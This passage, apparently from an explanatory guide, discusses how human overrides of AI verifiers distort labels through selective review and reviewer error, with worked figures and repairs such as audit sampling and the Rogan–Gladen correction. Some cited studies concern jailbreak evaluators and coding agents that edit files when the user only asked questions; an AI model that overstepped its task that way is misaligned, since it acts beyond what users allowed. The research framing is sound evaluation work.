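The evidence from child welfare is more favourable to people. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

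A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. For example, database queries returned zeros in place of information about a family's history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it had shown them a wrong score, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

This was a rare chance to see how people respond to real errors in a working system, though most of the errors were small and the recalculated score is itself only an estimate of risk. Overrides were more common where the tool had malfunctioned, but the finding doesn't show how many overrides were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not compare staff with the algorithm as the bail study did.

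Staff may have done better partly because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. But the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly, so extra information is evidently not enough. Angelova and colleagues summarise research on doctors that is similarly divided. One study found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

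All of these studies concern predictions or treatment choices, where even a good decision can turn out badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such tasks from diagnostic ones, which have an answer that a person could in principle find. Checking a revenue table is closer to diagnosis, because a reviewer who overrides the verdict can point to a page in the accounts that a colleague can look up the same day. Such overrides may be more accurate than those of bail judges, but none of these studies measured them.

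### Overrides made under pressure

People may also follow or reject advice because of the consequences they would face for the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A fall in overrides therefore does not by itself show that the advice or the decisions have improved.

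In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. This result is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation than if they went against one. Similarly, a reviewer who lets a verdict stand may agree with it or may only want to avoid responsibility for reversing it.

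### What an override settles

When a reviewer with the authority to release an item overrides a rejection, the item goes out. A team needs this authority because it can't wait for certainty about every item. But the authority comes from the reviewer's role and doesn't make her right. In the running example, all 100 overrides are equally valid as decisions, but 28 of the items are wrong.

People sometimes override a verifier without disputing its finding. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline worker can trust the tool's estimate of risk and still decide against an investigation, because she has to consider more than risk. Similarly, a manager may be right to release a report with an error the verifier correctly flagged, if releasing it late would be worse.

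A decision is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, even when it follows a careful discussion. Jin uses area chairs' decisions to judge how much each concern about a paper should count, but acknowledges that some accepted papers may contain serious faults that the chairs gave too little weight.

The log should therefore record the team's decision about an item separately from any findings about whether the item is correct. New evidence can change the findings without changing the record of the decision, although the team may then need to make a new decision. When the reader found the mistake in the revenue table, the record of the release stayed as it was. The reviewer had been entitled to release the table, even though the amount for 2021 was already wrong.

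## What goes wrong when overrides are treated as ground truth

A team can treat a log of overrides as an answer key, counting an item as wrong if a reviewer upheld its rejection and as right otherwise, whether a reviewer released it or nobody looked at it. The team can then score the verifier against these labels or train the verifier to reproduce them.

In the running example, reviewers see only the 220 rejected items. They override 100 of the rejections and uphold 120. The table compares what the team would conclude from these labels with the truth.

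| Measure | According to the labels | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's items that are wrong | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong items that the verifier catches | 100% | 70% |
| Accepted items that are wrong | 0% | 7.7% |
| Rejections that are correct | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| All verdicts that are correct | 90% | 86% |

The labels mark 120 items as wrong, and the verifier rejected all of them, so it seems to catch every error. But it also accepted 60 wrong items, which count as right because nobody reviewed them. Its rejections look less accurate than they are. Reviewers released 28 items that the verifier had correctly rejected and upheld 8 mistaken rejections, so they confirmed 120 rejections when 140 were correct. A manager who read these figures would conclude that the verifier is often too strict and never too lenient, and would probably loosen it.

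### Selective review and mistaken reviewers

The distortion comes from selective review, since the verdict determines which items a person looks at, and from reviewers' mistakes. The next table shows how each affects the share of wrong items that the verifier seems to catch.

| | Reviewers see only rejected items | Reviewers see every item |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never make mistakes | 100% | 70% |
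| Reviewers make the mistakes in the example | 100% | 50% |

With better reviewers, the figure for rejections would rise to its correct value of 63.6%, but the verifier would still seem to catch every wrong item. If the original reviewers checked every item, the verifier would look worse than it is. They would flag 120 accepted items, 72 of them mistakenly, so the labels would mark 240 items as wrong, and the verifier would have rejected only half of them.

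Statisticians call the effect of selective review *verification bias*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) connects it to a 1983 paper on medical tests by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, and gives a formula for what partial labels can establish without further assumptions. In the running example, even perfect labels for all 220 rejected items would show only that the producer is right on between 8% and 86% of its items and that the verifier's catch rate is between 15% and 100%. Reviewing the rejected items more carefully can't narrow these ranges, because all the uncertainty comes from the 780 items nobody has read.

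Researchers met both problems in other fields before AI agents became common. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines algorithms that advise people on decisions such as medical treatment. It distinguishes *selective labels*, which exist only for the cases someone chose to act on, from *measurement error*, where the recorded label differs from what people care about. For instance, a patient's medical costs are a poor measure of her medical need. The paper also re-examines earlier experiments on human and AI decisions and finds that only a small fraction studied such problems.

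Items that nobody reviews can account for most of the bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits labels that an AI model, Qwen, assigned to LinkedIn records for use in a statistical analysis. The first 350 audited records contained 62 misses and 8 false alarms. The paper attributes about 91% of the resulting bias to the misses (90% interval 58% to 99%), so its procedure directs the next round of auditing to records that the model had not flagged.

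This doesn't always hold. In the paper's simulation of random labelling errors, misses caused only 12% of the bias, and a large enough pilot audit correctly pointed to the flagged records instead. But the team needs some labels from both groups to tell which case it is in.

### What a verifier learns from overrides

Suppose the team tunes the verifier on the reviewers' decisions about the 220 rejected items and then runs it on a new batch of 1,000 items with the same mix. What the verifier learns depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes follow a pattern.

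The reviewers' mistakes might follow a pattern. The 28 wrong items they released could all be revenue tables that mix two definitions of revenue, and the 8 right items they held back could all have an unusual layout. A verifier that learns to recognise these two kinds of item will reproduce the reviewers' decisions exactly, including the mistakes. If the reviewers make mistakes at random instead, they will call each kind of wrong item wrong about 80% of the time and each kind of right item right about 90% of the time. In the ideal case, a verifier that learns the most common label for each kind will judge all 220 items correctly.

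| Verifier | Agreement with reviewers on the 220 items | Wrong items accepted, of 200 | Right items rejected, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54.5% | 60 | 80 |
| Tuned, reviewers' mistakes random | 83.6% | 60 | 0 |
| Tuned, reviewers' mistakes systematic | 100% | 88 | 8 |

A verifier that copied the reviewers' mistakes agrees with them every time. A team that chose verifiers by how often they agree with reviewers would therefore pick it over a more accurate one that learned none of those mistakes and disagrees when the reviewers are wrong.

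Copying the reviewers reduces the total number of mistakes from 140 to 96, because most of their overrides are correct. However, the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 44%, and the team cannot see the rise. The verifier now accepts the 28 badly made tables, so they no longer reach a reviewer. Reviewers receive 120 rejections and agree with all of them, so the override rate falls from 45% to zero, which looks like a great improvement. Automation bias can produce a similar fall without any tuning.

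Tuning on the rejected items also does not correct the 60 false acceptances the verifier started with, because they have no labels. Adding the accepted items to the training data as examples of correct work makes this worse, because it trains the verifier to accept those 60 items.

When several overrides point to the same cause, a safer response is to rewrite the verifier's criterion. Another person can read a written criterion and object to it, which is much harder to do with a pattern a model has learned from thousands of labels. *VeriLA* (2025) describes a verifier that uses criteria defined by people, but the verifier had not yet been tested with users when the paper was published.

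### Whether learning averages out the mistakes

Machine learning can cope well with imperfect labels when the errors are random and there is enough data. If reviewers wrongly label 30% of items at random, the majority of nine independent labels for the same kind of item will be correct about 90% of the time.

*Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) showed in an early simulation that an algorithm can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. In large physics experiments, people called shifters inspect charts of the incoming data for signs that a detector has malfunctioned. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial charts, flipped 30% of the correct labels at random, and rewarded an algorithm whenever its answer matched the resulting labels. Judged against the true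 labels, the algorithm exceeded the 70% accuracy of the labels it was trained on.

They then let the simulated shifter see the algorithm's answer and sometimes adopt it, more often when the algorithm was confident. The algorithm still passed 70%. They note that the algorithm would have stopped learning if the shifter had always followed it.

The conditions were favourable because the mistakes were random and the shifter labelled every chart, so there was no selective review. Jullian Parra and colleagues expected biased shifters to be the main difficulty in practice, because a group of non-experts can share a misunderstanding that the detector's specialists do not have. If nine shifters have all learned the same wrong rule, their labels are no more informative than one shifter's. They suggested showing specialists what a normal chart looks like according to the shifters' decisions, so that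 the specialists could spot such a rule.

Averaging over many labels also helps with training more than with measurement. In the running example, reviewers who slip at random still confirm 54.5% of the rejections on average, whether the team reviews 220 or 220,000 of them, so a larger log only makes that wrong figure more precise. The tuned verifier might have learned to ignore the reviewers' slips, but a team that scores it on their labels will count each of those slips as the verifier's error.

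### Knee X-rays and two answer keys

The choice of labels can change whether an AI system appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, about a month apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier. In the AI session, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's prediction and then gave a final answer.

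The 50 X-rays came from a public repository that labels each image. The classifier was trained on other images from the repository, and the researchers chose the 50 so that it agreed with the label on 35. The students' score against these labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help (p = 0.002).

The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiologists in training to grade the same images without seeing the labels, the predictions or one another's grades. After discussing their disagreements, the three graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. Of the 25 images the repository labelled healthy, they considered 14 doubtful and 5 diseased. On the 27 images the three could classify, the students scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the classifier, a difference that was no longer significant in the main statistical test (p = 0.178).

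Part of this change comes from having fewer images, since the repository's own labels also gave no significant gain on those 27. But assigning all the doubtful images to one class, which restored the full set of 50, did not bring the effect back. When students saw the classifier's prediction, their agreement with the repository rose by 7.7 percentage points on the doubtful images and by 2.5 points on the others. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from images where the classifier moved students towards an answer the panel did not consider settled. A verifier tuned and scored on overrides could raise its score in the same way, by learning the reviewers' habits in cases with no clear answer.

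Other findings changed along with the answer key. The share of decisions in which students accepted a wrong prediction fell from 15.6% to 7.8%. The personality trait most strongly associated with accuracy changed from extraversion, which went with lower accuracy, to neuroticism, which went with higher accuracy. Baltay and colleagues take this to show how fragile such findings are and draw no conclusion about personality. A team that ranks its reviewers against doubtful labels likewise risks getting a ranking that would change if the labels did.

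The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth. Its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18) and moderately well on whether the knee was diseased (0.38). They may have been more inclined to see signs of disease than the repository's readers were. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the result depended on which experts supplied the labels.

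### Second looks at disputed labels

Fresh judgements of cases where a verifier and a person disagree can show how often the person was wrong. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested an automated evaluator that decides whether an AI model gave harmful help in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. People labelled 600 responses, and the evaluator disagreed with them on 84. Reviewers who saw only the request and the response then labelled all 84 again.

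In 74 of these cases, the first labeller had found harmful help and the evaluator had not. The second look reversed 16 of those labels. In the other 10, the evaluator had found harmful help and the labeller had not, and the second look reversed 2. So about a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors were labelling errors. With the labels corrected, the evaluator's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false alarm rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

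Relabelling only the disagreements is itself selective review. It can only make the evaluator look better, because each reversal turns one of its apparent errors into a correct verdict. Nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the labeller agreed, although both could have been wrong. If 18 of those shared verdicts (3.5%) were wrong, the evaluator would have made as many errors as the first count suggested.

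A person can also apply the wrong test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) examines coding agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, and an AI judge decides whether the agent changed any files while answering. A person who reviewed ten of these cases without seeing the judge's verdicts disagreed with it on three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person assumed did not matter, but the written rubric counted any edit to a file.

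Lim and Neo attribute the disagreement to the person misreading the rubric, and they kept the judge's verdicts. If they had treated the person's labels as truth, they would have estimated that only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts were correct. Their decision is reasonable, but they made it after seeing which way the disagreements went, and only one person did the checking. Many users might also agree that a corrected comment is harmless. In that case, the remedy would be to rewrite the rubric and judge every case again.

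### Repairs

The most important repair is an audit sample of accepted items. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) provides a good example. The researchers randomly drew 400 of the 6,913 pairs of test cases that had passed their checks. Three reviewers examined each pair separately, without seeing any model's conclusions, and discussed their disagreements only afterwards. The reviewers took the original labels as given, so the audit could not find errors in those. Jullian Parra and colleagues built a similar safeguard into a version of their system that requests help only when needed. The shifter also labels a random tenth of the charts for which the system has not requested help.

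Each audited item must be weighted by the number of items it represents. If the team audits a tenth of the accepted items and all of the rejected ones, each audited acceptance counts as ten items and each audited rejection as one. Choi and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which they grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 labels, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. The typical error rose to 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group, because the small groups used up too many labels.

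The second repair is blind adjudication, which should include some cases where the verifier and the reviewer agreed. *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in medical notes written by AI, had doctors check both findings that its panel of models had confirmed and findings that the panel had rejected. The doctors, who could not see the panel's verdicts, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in one sample and 12 of 12 in another. They also rejected all 13 of the rejected findings they saw, although with so few cases the panel could still be wrong in a fifth of its rejections.

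Third, the team needs a fixed test set that it never uses for tuning, with labels from a more careful process than everyday overrides. On a set of 200 wrong and 200 right items, the verifier that copied its reviewers' systematic mistakes would accept about 88 of the wrong ones, up from 60 before tuning, and the team would see the harm that the overrides had hidden. The set loses its value if people keep adjusting the verifier until it scores well.

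Later outcomes can correct labels that everyone once accepted, as when a reader found the wrong amount in the revenue table five weeks after its release. But outcomes are selective too. Items the team never released have no outcome, and an item without complaints may be one that nobody has checked.

Finally, reviewers should be able to answer "indeterminate". The person who checked Lim and Neo's judges used "can't tell" for two cases where the record lacked enough evidence. Suppose reviewers audit 78 accepted items and find 12 wrong, 6 indeterminate and 60 right. The team can report an error rate, as judged by reviewers, of between 15% and 23%, depending on how the indeterminate items would be resolved. A form that forced a choice would have produced a single figure and hidden this uncertainty.

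### Correcting an audit for reviewers' mistakes

An audit sample removes the selection problem, but the reviewers who read it still make mistakes. If the team knows the reviewers' error rate, it can correct for those mistakes.

Let *q* be the share of accepted items that are wrong, as in the earlier cost calculation. Reviewers flag a share *d* of wrong items and a share *f* of right ones. The share of audited items that they flag, *x*, is therefore

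*x* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*x* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the running example, *d* is 80% and *f* is 10%, and reviewers would flag 120 of the 780 accepted items, or 15.4%. The formula gives (15.4% − 10%) / 70% = 7.7%, which is the true share of wrong items. Reviewers call 54.5% of the rejected items wrong, and the same correction gives the true 63.6%. These rates imply 60 wrong items among the acceptances and 140 among the rejections, so the team recovers the verifier's real catch rate of 70%.

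Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The AI judge that compares the criticisms correctly identifies 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matches 3.2% of the others. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes one of 20%. It makes the largest proportional difference when the thing being counted is rare, as errors among accepted items usually are.

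### How many items to audit

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it divides any sampling error in *x* by *d* − *f*. For a random sample of *n* accepted items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*x*(1 − *x*) / *n*) / (*d* − *f*)

If the team audits 78 of the accepted items and reviewers flag 12, the estimate is 7.7% with a margin of about 11 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 19%, so the audit is too imprecise to show whether the verifier is excellent or poor. If reviewers flagged only 7 items, the formula would return a negative number.

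Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would require auditing about 2,550 items, more than three batches' worth of acceptances. At 5 per review, that would cost 12,750. If reviewers never made mistakes, they would need to read only about 680 items for the same precision.

The calculation also assumes the team knows *d* and *f* exactly. The result is especially sensitive to *f* because most accepted items are right, so even a low *f* produces many mistaken flags. With 15.4% of items flagged and *d* at 80%, the corrected share is 13.8% if reviewers wrongly flag 5% of right items, and 0.6% if they wrongly flag 15%. Suppose the team had estimated *f* from 100 items it knew to be right. An approximation from Choi and colleagues shows that this alone would leave a margin of about 8 points, however many accepted items the team audited.

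Overestimating *d* makes the corrected error rate too low. *One note in three* cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while the company's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes. The company has an interest in this result, but a reviewer's catch rate could well be far below 80%. If reviewers in the example caught only 25% of wrong items and still wrongly flagged 10% of right ones, the same 15.4% would correct to an error rate of 36%.

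The team can reach the same precision with fewer audited items by settling each flag with a decisive check, such as looking up the amount in the company's accounts. This removes the mistaken flags, so *f* becomes zero, and the team divides the share of confirmed errors (48 of 780, or 6.2%) by 80% to get 7.7%. For a margin of 2 points, the team then needs about 870 audited items instead of 2,550. It still has to know *d*, because checking the flags doesn't find errors that the reviewer missed.

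Replacing the reviewers with another AI model saves less human work than it might seem to, because people must first measure the model's error rates. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to text questions. Even under ideal assumptions, only 6 of the pairings needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit of the same precision, and no pairing did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it as the judge would have taken about four times as many human labels as having people check the answers themselves.
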